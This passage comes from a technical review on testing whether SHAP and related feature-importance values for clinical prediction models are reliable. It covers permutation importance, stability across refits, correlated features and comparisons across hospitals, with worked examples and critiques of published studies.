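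The algorithm also estimates its sampling error. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below about 1% of the range of the values. With this rule, the algorithm needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every patient's loss separately and averaging. But Loecher found the SAGE code extremely slow and reported only limited results with it.

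Covert and colleagues corrupted one feature at a time in the test data from a bank's telephone marketing dataset. They moved every month forward by one, or recorded call lengths in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Each change made the model less accurate, and comparing SAGE values from the corrupted and clean data showed which feature was responsible.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit features the model does not use because they are correlated with important ones. This is true of SAGE's formal definition, which uses the conditional method. Covert and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the marginal method, which gives an unused feature a value of zero apart from sampling noise, though this method risks making the model extrapolate.

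### Permutation importance on training and test data

Permutation importance is simpler. The researcher computes the model's error on a set of patients, shuffles one feature's values among them and computes the error again. The feature's importance is the new error minus the old one, or the ratio of the two. Averaging over several shuffles makes the result more stable. The lung cancer classifier of Prelaj and colleagues has nine features, so shuffling each feature ten times in the 274 test patients takes 24,660 predictions. KernelSHAP takes more predictions than that to explain one patient with 200 background patients.

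In *PFI*, a chapter on choosing between training and test data, Dankers explains that importance in the training set shows which features the model has learned to use, while importance in the test set shows which features improve its predictions for new patients. A feature with high importance in the training set and almost none in the test set is a sign of overfitting.

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates this on the Titanic data with two added columns of random numbers, one continuous and one with three categories. The random forest had an accuracy of 1.000 in the training set and 0.814 in the test set. Shuffling the random columns hardly affected accuracy in the test set, but it clearly reduced accuracy in the training set. The developers then required at least 20 passengers in every leaf. The two accuracies became 0.810 and 0.832,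 and the random columns lost importance in both sets. This agrees with a result in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, where the MDI credit that noise features can collect falls roughly in inverse proportion to the minimum leaf size.

The size of the importance values matters more than their order. Dankers simulated an outcome that depended on four features and fitted a boosted tree model. When he made the model overfit, the range of importance values became much wider in the training set and hardly changed in the test set. The four features kept the same order throughout, so comparing ranks would not have revealed the overfitting.

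The table gives the results of these methods for the severity example, ignoring sampling noise in the test set:

| Measure | x1, training | x1, test | x2, training | x2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Outcome-weighted SHAP value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance (difference) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

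Only the first row fails to distinguish x2 from a real feature. But sampling noise can be large in a real test set. If the random variation in severity has a standard deviation of 2, the estimated harm from x2 in a test set of 274 patients would usually be between 0.01 and 0.49. With 60 patients, x2 would often appear to help. This noise may be why permutation importance scored only 0.65 in Loecher's 50-feature simulation, no better than ordinary SHAP values. The real features there had weak effects, so their importance was hard to distinguish from zero.

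When features are correlated, as creatinine and urea are, shuffling only one can make the model extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) criticises both permutation methods and SHAP for ignoring this. If the model uses both features, each can also look less important than it is, because the other still carries much of the information.

Covert and colleagues' results suggest that SAGE's more careful treatment of feature combinations makes little difference on ordinary tabular data. They trained new models on thousands of feature subsets and measured how well the total importance of each model's features correlated with its loss. On their bank, bicycle hire and credit datasets, the correlations for SAGE and permutation importance differed by at most 0.002.

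### Shuffling a column before fitting the model

Permutation importance shuffles a feature after the model has learned to use it. Shuffling the feature before fitting a new model shows how much credit the feature would get if it contained no information.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) used this as a control for SHAP values. The task was to predict which neoantigens, mutated protein fragments from tumours, provoke an immune response. The dataset had 199 neoantigens from 173 genes, so at least 147 genes appeared only once. A model with a separate weight for each gene can therefore memorise individual outcomes.

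In models of that kind, the gene received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the total SHAP value. When González shuffled the gene labels among the neoantigens and repeated the analysis, the now meaningless labels received just as much. Removing the gene from the models confirmed that it was unnecessary. The most useful feature was the HLA allele, the patient's version of the molecule that displays such fragments on the cell surface. Removing it made all twelve types of model worse.

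The gene accounted for at most 3.7% of the total in tree-based models, probably because a tree needs a whole split to separate one gene from the rest. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in Loecher's simulations, where forests overstated the importance of features with many categories. The encoding probably explains the difference. González gave each gene its own yes-or-no column, while each of Loecher's features could be split in many ways. A clinical model with a column for every diagnosis code or every ward could have the same problem as González's linear models.

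The control requires at least one extra fit for each feature. A single shuffle can produce an unusually high or low value by chance, so it is better to shuffle several times and compare the real feature with the whole range of results.

### Interval-valued SHAP

Zhu and colleagues proposed a check that keeps a tree's splits fixed and estimates how much each SHAP value would change if the training set had included a few more patients with unknown outcomes. It needs neither new outcomes nor a second model.

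If n of the N training patients in a leaf had the outcome, the leaf's value is n/N. Adding m patients with unknown outcomes could put the value anywhere from n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m). For a leaf with 2 deaths among 2 patients, two extra patients change the value from 1.00 to a range of 0.50 to 1.00. For a leaf with 60 deaths among 200 patients, they change it from 0.30 to a range of only 0.297 to 0.307. SHAP values that depend on leaves with few patients therefore have wide intervals.

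A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so the algorithm can find its lowest possible value by placing the extra patients one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the SHAP value most. It finds the highest possible value in the same way. The running time is proportional to the number of extra patients times the number of leaves, and Zhu and colleagues mostly used two extra patients. For random forests, they use a faster approximation that can make the intervals too wide.

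In one example, a decision tree predicted that a patient did not have diabetes. According to the SHAP values, glucose lowered the predicted risk by 0.137 (interval 0.133 to 0.141) and body mass index lowered it by 0.130 (interval 0.122 to 0.135). These intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which feature contributed more. Both are well above the interval for age, 0.053 to 0.073.

Zhu and colleagues replaced each SHAP value with the smallest absolute value in its interval before averaging, to reduce the credit given to noise. In their version of the 50-feature simulation, this method scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP values and 0.85 for out-of-bag values. Loecher's shrunk values scored 0.79 in the same simulation, compared with 0.89 in his own paper.

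Tree size may explain the disagreement. Loecher allowed leaves with a single row, while Zhu and colleagues used minimum leaf sizes of 5, 10 or 20 in their main experiments. If they used the same minimums here, their forests had less noise to remove. They also ran only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, which is too few to rank methods with such similar scores. Shrinking probably helps most when a forest is badly overfitted, and setting a minimum leaf size may make it unnecessary.

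The intervals are more convincing as a warning about unstable SHAP values. Zhu and colleagues retrained models on 100 resampled versions of each training set and compared the spread of the SHAP values with the width of the intervals. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. They state that the method does not test a model on new patients. A split on noise will still have narrow intervals if it leaves hundreds of patients on each side.

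### Choosing a check

Permutation importance on the training and test sets is the best first check for most clinical papers. It works with any model and needs only the outcomes that the researchers already used to calculate the two AUCs. If the test set has few deaths, it also helps to compare two models fitted to different halves of the training data. None of these checks will detect a leaked billing code, because the code also predicts the outcome in the test set.

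| Check | What it needs | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values from two models | Two fits on separate halves of the data | Features that the models use differently | Noise in linear models, if the researcher looks only at R² |
| Outcome-weighted SHAP values | SHAP values and outcomes for held-out patients | Features whose SHAP values do not follow the outcome | Real effects that the model exaggerates |
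| Loss attribution for trees | A tree-based model, background data and held-out outcomes | Features that stop helping or start to increase the error, including over time | Weak effects in small test sets |
| SAGE | Any model, background data, held-out outcomes and many predictions | Features that increase the error in new patients | Weak effects in small test sets |
| Permutation importance on both sets | Any model and the outcomes in both sets | Features that reduce the error only in the training set | Real features with a close substitute |
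| Shuffled column | At least one extra fit per feature | Credit that a feature would get without any information | Chance patterns, if the researcher shuffles only once |
| Interval-valued SHAP | A tree-based model and the patient counts in its leaves | SHAP values that depend on very few patients | Splits on noise that leave many patients in each leaf |

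## How much attributions change when the model is refitted

Loecher's two-model check fits each model to only half of the patients. Cross-validation refits the model on more of them, and many clinical papers already use it to estimate the AUC. Comparing SHAP values between folds adds only a few steps:

1. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, refit the model, including any step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing blood results.
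2. Use that model to compute SHAP values only for the patients in the fold left out. Use the same background sample for all five models.
3. For each feature, record the mean absolute SHAP value, the rank and the direction of the effect.
4. Compare the folds. Five folds make ten pairs, so there are ten rank correlations to report.

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) instead ranks features in each fold by the sum of their signed SHAP values, on the hypothesis that a feature may be unreliable if its values are positive for some patients and negative for others. But positive and negative values cancel, as in the COMPAS comparison, so an important feature can have a sum near zero.

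### A stroke model over five folds

*Explaining XGBoost model predictions with SHAP values*, an online notebook, compares folds for a model that predicts whether a stroke patient will receive thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots. Each of the five models learned from about 71,000 patients and explained the other 17,760 or so. Their accuracy ranged from 0.844 to 0.853. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP values of the top five features, in log-odds:

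| Feature | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke type | 2.26 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Time from arrival to scan | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Stroke severity | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Onset time known precisely | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Disability before the stroke | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The features rank in the same order in every fold, but the SHAP value for time to scan is 18% lower in fold 5 than in fold 1, and its lead over stroke severity shrinks from 0.27 to 0.03. Some of this change may come from the background data, because the notebook used each fold's own training patients as the background.

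XGBoost's built-in importance measure was also consistent across the five folds, but it ranked the features differently from SHAP. Anticoagulant use ranked second by XGBoost's measure and sixth by SHAP, while time to scan ranked seventh by XGBoost's measure and second by SHAP. Consistency between folds therefore doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

Few clinical studies have 71,000 training patients. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the training data grew, so attributions should differ more between refits in smaller studies.

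### Why folds agree too easily

With 100 patients and five folds, each model trains on 80 patients, and any two models share 60 of them, or 75%. With ten folds, they share 89%. This overlap makes the models' results more similar. For a quantity that behaves like an average over the training patients, such as a regression coefficient in a large sample, the estimates from two models with five folds typically differ by only half as much as estimates from two separate samples of the same size (√0.25 = 0.5).

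A feature unrelated to the outcome can look consistent across the refits in five-fold cross-validation. Suppose its coefficient in the full dataset is, by chance, two standard errors above zero. Leaving out a fifth of the patients typically moves the coefficient by about half a standard error, so it will almost certainly be positive in all five refits, and the SHAP values will then show the same direction each time.

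Repeated cross-validation still produces overlapping training sets. In the hip fracture study, Chen and colleagues fitted each model 50 times, but two training sets from different repeats share 80% of their patients on average. They used a corrected t-test to account for this overlap when comparing AUCs. With 50 splits that each leave out a fifth of the patients, the usual form of this correction makes the standard error about 3.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues did not apply a similar correction to the SHAP rankings, so the recurrence of features such as blood urea nitrogen and age is weaker evidence than 50 separate studies of 70 patients would provide.

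Refitting the model on bootstrap samples of the patients gives a more realistic spread of attributions. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrained a model for patients with diabetes on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded how often each feature ranked in the top ten. At least for simple models, bootstrap refits differ from each other about as much as models fitted to fresh samples do. However, the refits all draw on the same dataset, so a strong chance pattern in it will appear in most of them. Bootstrap samples also repeat some patients, which can make a flexible model overfit more.

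### Separating the sources of variation

From one fold to the next, the explained patients and the training patients both change, and so may the random choices that the algorithm makes. To measure one source of variation, a researcher has to hold the others fixed:

| Source | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients explained | Bootstrap samples of the explained patients | Fitted model, background data |
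| Patients trained on | Bootstrap samples of the training set | Seed, explained patients, background data |
| Random seed | Seed used in fitting | Training set, explained patients, background data |

The choice of which patients to explain often affects attributions least. *φ-Table* (2025) found that SHAP rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 explained rows were already stable when compared with rankings based on up to 600.

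Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how SHAP rankings change across refits on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, which form 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if its order in the ranking reversed in more than 10% of refits. Changing only the seed made 102 pairs unstable, and changing both the seed and the split into training and test data made 162 unstable. They attribute the difference to the change in which samples were explained, but a new split also changes the training samples, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

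Another of their experiments varied only the training data. With the seed fixed and the model refitted on 50 random subsets, each containing 80% of the samples, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed changed. The count would probably be higher if each model were trained on new patients, because any two subsets shared about 80% of their samples.

Changing the seed has no effect if the algorithm makes no random choices. Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from 50 XGBoost models when every tree used all rows and all features. These are XGBoost's default settings, although they report that it samples 80% of rows by default. Their code example changes only the seed, not the sampling settings, so anyone who copies it will probably fit the same model 25 times and find perfect stability.

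In their study of first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues fitted models for all 49 combinations of seven simulated datasets and seven model seeds. For the usual workflow, which picks the best of 30 tuned models, the dataset explained 37.6% of the variation in SHAP importance and the model seed 40.6%. The other 21.8% came from combinations of the two and from noise. The seed probably also influenced which settings the search selected, so its share may be lower in a study that fixes the settings in advance.

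Hwang and colleagues compared how much SHAP attributions disagreed when they changed the model seed and when they changed the background sample. Changing the seed generally caused more disagreement on a diabetes dataset with 392 rows, while changing the background sample generally caused more on income and credit datasets with about 45,000 rows.

### Neural networks trained on few samples

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied neural networks that classify human lung cells by influenza infection. The networks used protein, lipid and metabolite measurements from two datasets of 120 and 60 samples. To see how much the feature rankings depend on chance, they trained ten networks for each setting on the smaller dataset. The ten networks differed in their random starting weights and in dropout, which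 randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The eight features with the best average rank ranged from the top 1% in some runs to the middle in others. Some features that usually ranked very low occasionally came near the top, so a researcher who trained only one network could have reported one of them as a biomarker. The researcher would not have been able to detect this problem from accuracy, since in a related experiment on the same 60 samples, every network classified the held-out samples perfectly.

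Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 random noise features to the metabolite data. As the noise increased, the ranking of the real features moved further from the original, measured by a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top ranks. Making the metabolite part of the network larger and the protein part smaller made the ranking more stable in one design and less stable in another. They recommend training several networks and checking how much each feature's rank varies between them.

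### What a pooled plot hides

Many studies combine the held-out SHAP values from all folds in one summary plot. *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* does this for four types of model. Such a plot doesn't show which fold's model produced each dot.

Suppose a standardised feature has a coefficient of 0.5 in three folds and −0.3 in the other two. In a beeswarm plot that pools the folds, the feature's row has red dots (high feature values) on both sides of zero, which looks like an interaction within one model. Its pooled mean absolute SHAP value is 0.34, which looks fairly large even though the direction of the effect differs between models.

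In the hip fracture study, Chen and colleagues instead averaged each patient's SHAP values before plotting them. Each patient had ten values, because they were in the left-out fold once per repeat. Values with opposite signs partly cancel, so a feature whose sign changes between models gets a narrower row in the plot. The averaged plot still doesn't show how much the values varied between models, so their separate report of each feature's rank across the 50 splits is useful.

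An overall SHAP plot can rank a feature highly even when its permutation importance is inconsistent between folds. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* (Kemik, Gören and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 723 people who had lung cancer surgery, 52 of whom had a recurrence. FEV1/FVC, a measure of lung function, ranked second in the overall SHAP summary, but its permutation importance was near zero and varied in an inconsistent way between folds. Only 22 patients with a recurrence had a recorded FEV1/FVC value, or four to five per fold. The average value was also nearly the same in patients with a recurrence (74.0%) as in those without (73.3%), so the random forest had probably split on chance patterns.

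A small summary plot for each fold, or a table like the one for the stroke model, avoids these problems.

### How correlated features swap credit

Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, so a model that includes both creatinine and estimated kidney function has two versions of much the same information. In a made-up example, c is standardised creatinine and k is standardised kidney function, with the sign reversed so that higher values are worse for both. Their correlation is 0.95. Three refits produce different linear scores, with these mean absolute SHAP values:

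| Refit | Score | Creatinine | Kidney function | Both, summed for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8c + 0.2k | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.2c + 0.8k | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| C | 1.5c − 0.5k | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The scores from refits A and B have a correlation of 0.98, so the two models rank patients almost identically, but the order of importance of the two features is reversed. In refit C, worse kidney function appears to lower the risk, yet the model's scores still have a correlation of at least 0.92 with those from A and B.

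High correlation between two features isn't enough to make their importance ranking reverse often when the model is refitted. In the breast cancer data of Caraker and colleagues, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48% of refits. Average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order reversed in only 2% of refits.

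The same study found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 52 of 77 public datasets. This included 6 of the 9 datasets classed as healthcare, although one of those 9 is about software defects. A dataset with hundreds of pairs needs only one unstable pair to be counted, so the survey shows that swaps are common but not that most rankings are useless.

Attributions also change greatly in heart disease data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) fitted each model in an ensemble to a different bootstrap sample of the Framingham data. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two features in one model and near the bottom in some of the others.

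### Summing over related features

SHAP values can be added across features, so a researcher can give creatinine and kidney function one joint value. The researcher has to add the two signed values for each patient first, then average the absolute values of these sums. In refit C, adding the two mean absolute values instead would give 1.60, about twice the correct 0.83, because the two features mostly push predictions in opposite directions. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) uses the correct order to combine all the columns that preprocessing creates from one clinical variable.

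The stroke model shows why summing SHAP values is useful for categories. It has a separate column for each of 132 hospital teams. The highest median mean absolute SHAP value among these columns is only 0.035, and one team's value varied 25-fold between folds. Yet a hospital's SHAP value closely follows how often it gives thrombolysis (R² = 0.86). Summing the SHAP values of all 132 columns for each patient would give the hospital a single row that readers could compare with stroke severity.

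Researchers should choose the groups before they see the SHAP values, using clinical knowledge or correlations, because a group chosen afterwards can hide an awkward result. A grouped value can't show which of two tests a doctor could stop ordering. Chen and colleagues dropped creatinine before fitting and kept estimated kidney function, so attribution can't shift between the two when the model is refitted. The attribution for kidney function then includes whatever creatinine would have contributed, so a high rank would not mean that it is the better measure.

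### First-mover bias and averaging

Boosted trees can exaggerate the difference in attribution between correlated features. Each tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. If the first tree splits on creatinine, it removes part of the signal that creatinine shares with kidney function. According to Caraker and colleagues, creatinine then has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, so later trees keep splitting on it and the difference grows. They call this first-mover bias.

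They tested the idea on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 50 features, arranged in ten groups of five correlated features. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the SHAP rankings of 50 repeated runs, and did the same for the breast cancer data:

| Data | Best of 30 tuned models | One model with about 15,000 trees | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
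| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | Not reported | 0.862 | 0.925 |

Adding trees to one model made the ranking less stable, as expected from first-mover bias. To counter this bias, DASH trains 200 XGBoost models with different settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values for each patient. In this simulation, averaging 30 models that differed only in their seed worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from averaging separately trained models rather than from the selection. On the breast cancer data, an ordinary random forest reached 0.922, almost the same as DASH.

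The simulated gains in the table are small, and the breast cancer gain is large partly because the usual workflow could select a model with different settings in each run. When the simulated outcome depended on curved effects and interactions, every method was less stable, but DASH had a larger advantage over the best single model. At a correlation of 0.9, the best single model scored 0.811, averaging over seeds scored 0.857, and DASH scored 0.887. The variety of models in DASH may therefore matter for such outcomes.

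Averaging SHAP values across the refitted models gives the exact SHAP values of a model that averages their predictions, provided that all the models use the same background data and output scale. The averaged values are a good explanation if the hospital uses that averaged model, but if it uses only one of the 30 models, they describe a different model from the one making the predictions.

Averaging may also take more models than the minimum of 25 that Caraker and colleagues recommend. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the order reversed 45% of the time with one model, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. They report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was only one such average and nothing to compare it with. Their formula for the number of models needed to reduce the reversal rate to 5% is 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average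 difference in importance between two features and σ is its standard deviation across models. For a pair that reverses 45% of the time, this gives about 160 models. If two features are equally important, no number of models will settle their order, and a paper should report a tie.

### Whether any threshold for "stable" is justified

Published thresholds for stability vary widely. Besides its top-ten rule, *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* requires that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of a feature's mean absolute SHAP value be below 30%, and that the feature's direction be the same in at least 85% of resamples. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, which predicts lasting nerve pain after shingles, treats a coefficient of variation below 5% over 100 random splits as a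 sign of high robustness. *Resting-State Magnetoencephalography Functional Connectivity in Cervical Spondylotic Myelopathy* calls a feature stable if the selection step keeps it in at least four of five folds. None of the three papers estimates how often a noise feature would pass its rules.

In a large-sample regression, bootstrap coefficients vary around the full-data coefficient with a standard deviation of about one standard error. A feature therefore meets the 85% rule, keeping the same sign in at least 85% of refits, if its full-data coefficient is more than about 1.04 standard errors from zero. This happens by chance for about 30% of noise features. Even with a 95% rule, about 10% would pass.

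The chance that a randomly ranked feature meets a top-rank rule depends on the number of features in the model. In a 12-feature model like the brain bleed classifier, such a feature is in the top ten 83% of the time. In the hip fracture models, which have 21 features, it is in the top five 24% of the time.

The choice of measure can also change which model appears most stable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained each type of model with 20 seeds on 47 features. A linear model had the most stable overall ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a basic neural network. The tree ensembles' low-ranked features had values near zero and often changed places,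 which lowered the correlation without affecting the top five.

Hwang and colleagues tried to calibrate their thresholds by measuring how much rankings differ when a random process shuffles a shared order to various degrees. They set the threshold at the smallest average disagreement this process produces. They caution that exceeding it doesn't establish statistical significance or practical harm, and the result depends on how much shuffling the researcher allows.

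Shuffling the outcomes gives a more relevant reference for a clinical study. The researcher randomly reassigns the outcomes among patients, repeats the whole cross-validation, and records how stable the top features appear. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement the overlap between folds produces when no feature predicts the outcome. It doesn't show whether features above a given stability threshold are more likely to predict outcomes in new patients, which no study described here has tested. Papers should therefore report how much each feature's SHAP values vary between refits, as *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends, rather than only calling the feature stable.

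## Comparing SHAP values across hospitals and periods

SHAP plots can differ between hospitals or years simply because the patients differ. The lung cancer study had hardly any fully active patients in Chicago, so a summary plot for that hospital would have almost no dots for them, regardless of what the model had learned.

### One model at four hospitals

In a made-up example, a logistic regression predicts death in hospital. The predicted log-odds are −1.5 for a 65-year-old with normal creatinine. Each additional year of age adds 0.05, and raised creatinine adds 1. The training patients and the background data both come from hospital A, where patients are 55, 65 or 75 years old in equal numbers and 30% of each age group have raised creatinine. The SHAP value for age is therefore −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and the SHAP value for creatinine is 0.7 if it is raised and −0.3 if it is normal.

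The table shows what happens when three other hospitals use the same model:

| Hospital | Difference from A | Mean absolute SHAP value, age | Mean absolute SHAP value, creatinine | AUC | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 25% | 25% |
| B | Every patient is 10 years older | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 34% | 34% |
| C | Age has no effect on the risk of death | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 25% | 24% |
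| D | The log-odds of death are 1.5 lower for every patient | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 25% | 7% |

Hospital B has covariate shift. Its SHAP values for age are 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so age overtakes creatinine as the most important feature, although the model is the same and its predictions are still correct. Age doesn't separate patients any better at B than at A, since the standard deviation of its SHAP values is 0.41 at both hospitals. The values have only moved away from zero, which represents the average age at A. The standard deviation is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean absolute value.

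Hospitals C and D have concept shift, but their summary plots are identical to A's. At C, the model still gives older patients a higher risk although they are no more likely to die, and the AUC falls. At D, the model ranks patients as well as before but predicts more than three times as many deaths as occur. Detecting this overprediction requires checking calibration, which is how well the predicted risks agree with the actual rates, because neither the SHAP plot nor the AUC shows it.

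### Reading SHAP values and performance together

| SHAP values | Performance | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Stable | The patients are alike and the model works about as well as before | Check for noise features using the outcomes |
| Different | Stable | Covariate shift that the model can handle, as at hospital B | Look for kinds of patients who were rare in the training set |
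| Similar | Falling | Concept shift, as at C and D, or a change in how staff record the outcome | Recalibrate if the ranking of patients still holds, otherwise refit |
| Different | Falling | Covariate shift, concept shift or both, or a change in units or coding | Check the data, then measure performance in patients who resemble the training patients |

Researchers should compare an external AUC with the AUC on the original test set. If they use the training AUC instead, ordinary overfitting can look like concept shift. Narrower rows in the new SHAP plot suggest that the patients are more alike, which can also lower the AUC without concept shift.

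Checks of whether a model's performance is stable have to include calibration, because it can get worse while the AUC holds steady. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency attendances at an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023 on a total of 455,496 attendances. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 they report for the training period. But the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day. Their SHAP plot pools all six years and comes from a version of the model that they refitted every quarter, so it can't show whether the attributions changed.

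Performance measures can also move in opposite directions. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses glucose sensor readings to predict low blood glucose within the next hour. When glucose was generally low, the current reading became less important and measures of variability became more important. The AUC fell, but average precision rose, as it tends to when the outcome is more common. After adjustment for sample size, periods of highly variable glucose differed most from the training data, yet the AUC hardly changed and the model detected a larger share of the low-glucose events. A large shift in the features is therefore not enough reason to retrain a model.

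### Four comparisons between hospitals

In *Development and validation of a multimodal interpretable machine learning model*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used seven features to identify osteoporosis in people with type 2 diabetes. They trained an XGBoost model on 682 patients from one Chinese hospital and tested it on 170 others from the same hospital and 126 from a second one. The AUC was 0.877 for the training patients, 0.839 for the test patients from the same hospital and 0.911 for those from the second. They write in their methods section that they computed SHAP values for the training and external patients and compared the rankings. However, they give only one ranking in their results, led by age, haemoglobin and uric acid, and don't report how the two compared.

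That comparison could have detected a difference in case mix large enough to reorder the features. An older external population would probably have changed the positions of two features, age and a score for abdominal fat, because the score's formula includes age. Matching feature rankings would not have ruled out concept shift.

The published ages also contain errors, which matters because age is the top-ranked feature. Among training patients without osteoporosis, the median age is given as 66, with quartiles of 43 and 59. Among those with osteoporosis, it is given as 75, with quartiles of 61 and 74. A median can't lie outside the quartiles, and a lower quartile of 43 is impossible in a study that enrolled only people aged 45 or older. The mistakes may be confined to the table, but the researchers should check the ages the model used before anyone interprets the ranking. The confidence interval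 for the external AUC (0.879 to 0.943) is also narrower than the one for the training AUC (0.830 to 0.923), although it is based on less than a fifth as many patients.

*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) reports SHAP results for a second hospital. Its 15-feature XGBoost model predicts which patients will be referred for invasive coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter) within 90 days of a CT scan of the same arteries. The model had an AUC of 0.698 in cross-validation on 8,823 patients in Calgary and 0.687 on 10,596 patients in Edmonton. Age, use of nitrates (drugs for angina) and low HDL cholesterol had the most influence on its predictions in both cities.

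They computed the external SHAP values to assess whether the model's reasoning transferred to other populations. But a fixed model will rank features in much the same way for similar patients, whether or not those features predict referral in the new population. The patients here were similar in age, with a median of 59 in Calgary and 57 in Edmonton. The comparison could, however, have detected a difference in the patients. For example, 10.2% of Calgary patients used nitrates, compared with 6.1% of Edmonton patients. In a model without interactions, and with Calgary as the background, this difference alone would make the mean absolute SHAP value for nitrates about 18% lower in Edmonton.

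The same study includes a likely case of concept shift. Doctors referred 13.2% of patients in Calgary and 12.0% in Edmonton, but only 3.0% of the 9,859 patients in Ottawa, who were similar in age and sex. Chunta and colleagues think differences in referral thresholds and access to the procedure explain the lower rate better than differences in the patients. If so, Ottawa resembles hospital D, and no SHAP plot would reveal the problem. Chunta and colleagues recommend adjusting the model to the local referral rate before using it at a new site.

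*Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, 2026) had a better design for comparing hospitals but did not use it for that. The study included 35,702 patients at three Japanese hospitals belonging to one medical school. The researchers trained models on two hospitals and tested them on the third, repeating this until each hospital had been held out. When the models included data from during and just after surgery, the pooled AUCs for three algorithms were 0.810 to 0.817. Calibration varied between hospitals, and overall the predicted risks were too high.

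For each held-out hospital, they computed SHAP values for up to 2,000 patients, then pooled the three sets. They report that the length of the operation was the most influential feature in all three algorithms. This comparison could have revealed a feature that only one algorithm relied on, but not a difference between hospitals. The hospitals' patients did differ, with median age ranging from 58 to 68 and median fluid balance during surgery from 785 to 1,050 mL. Sampling 2,000 patients from each hospital also means that a third of the pooled SHAP values come from the smallest one, although it treated only 17% of the patients.

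Separate plots for the three hospitals would help, but each would come from a different fitted model, so a difference between plots could be due to either the patients or the refitting. Applying all three models to all three samples would help distinguish these causes, though the researchers would have to account for some combinations using patients the model was trained on.

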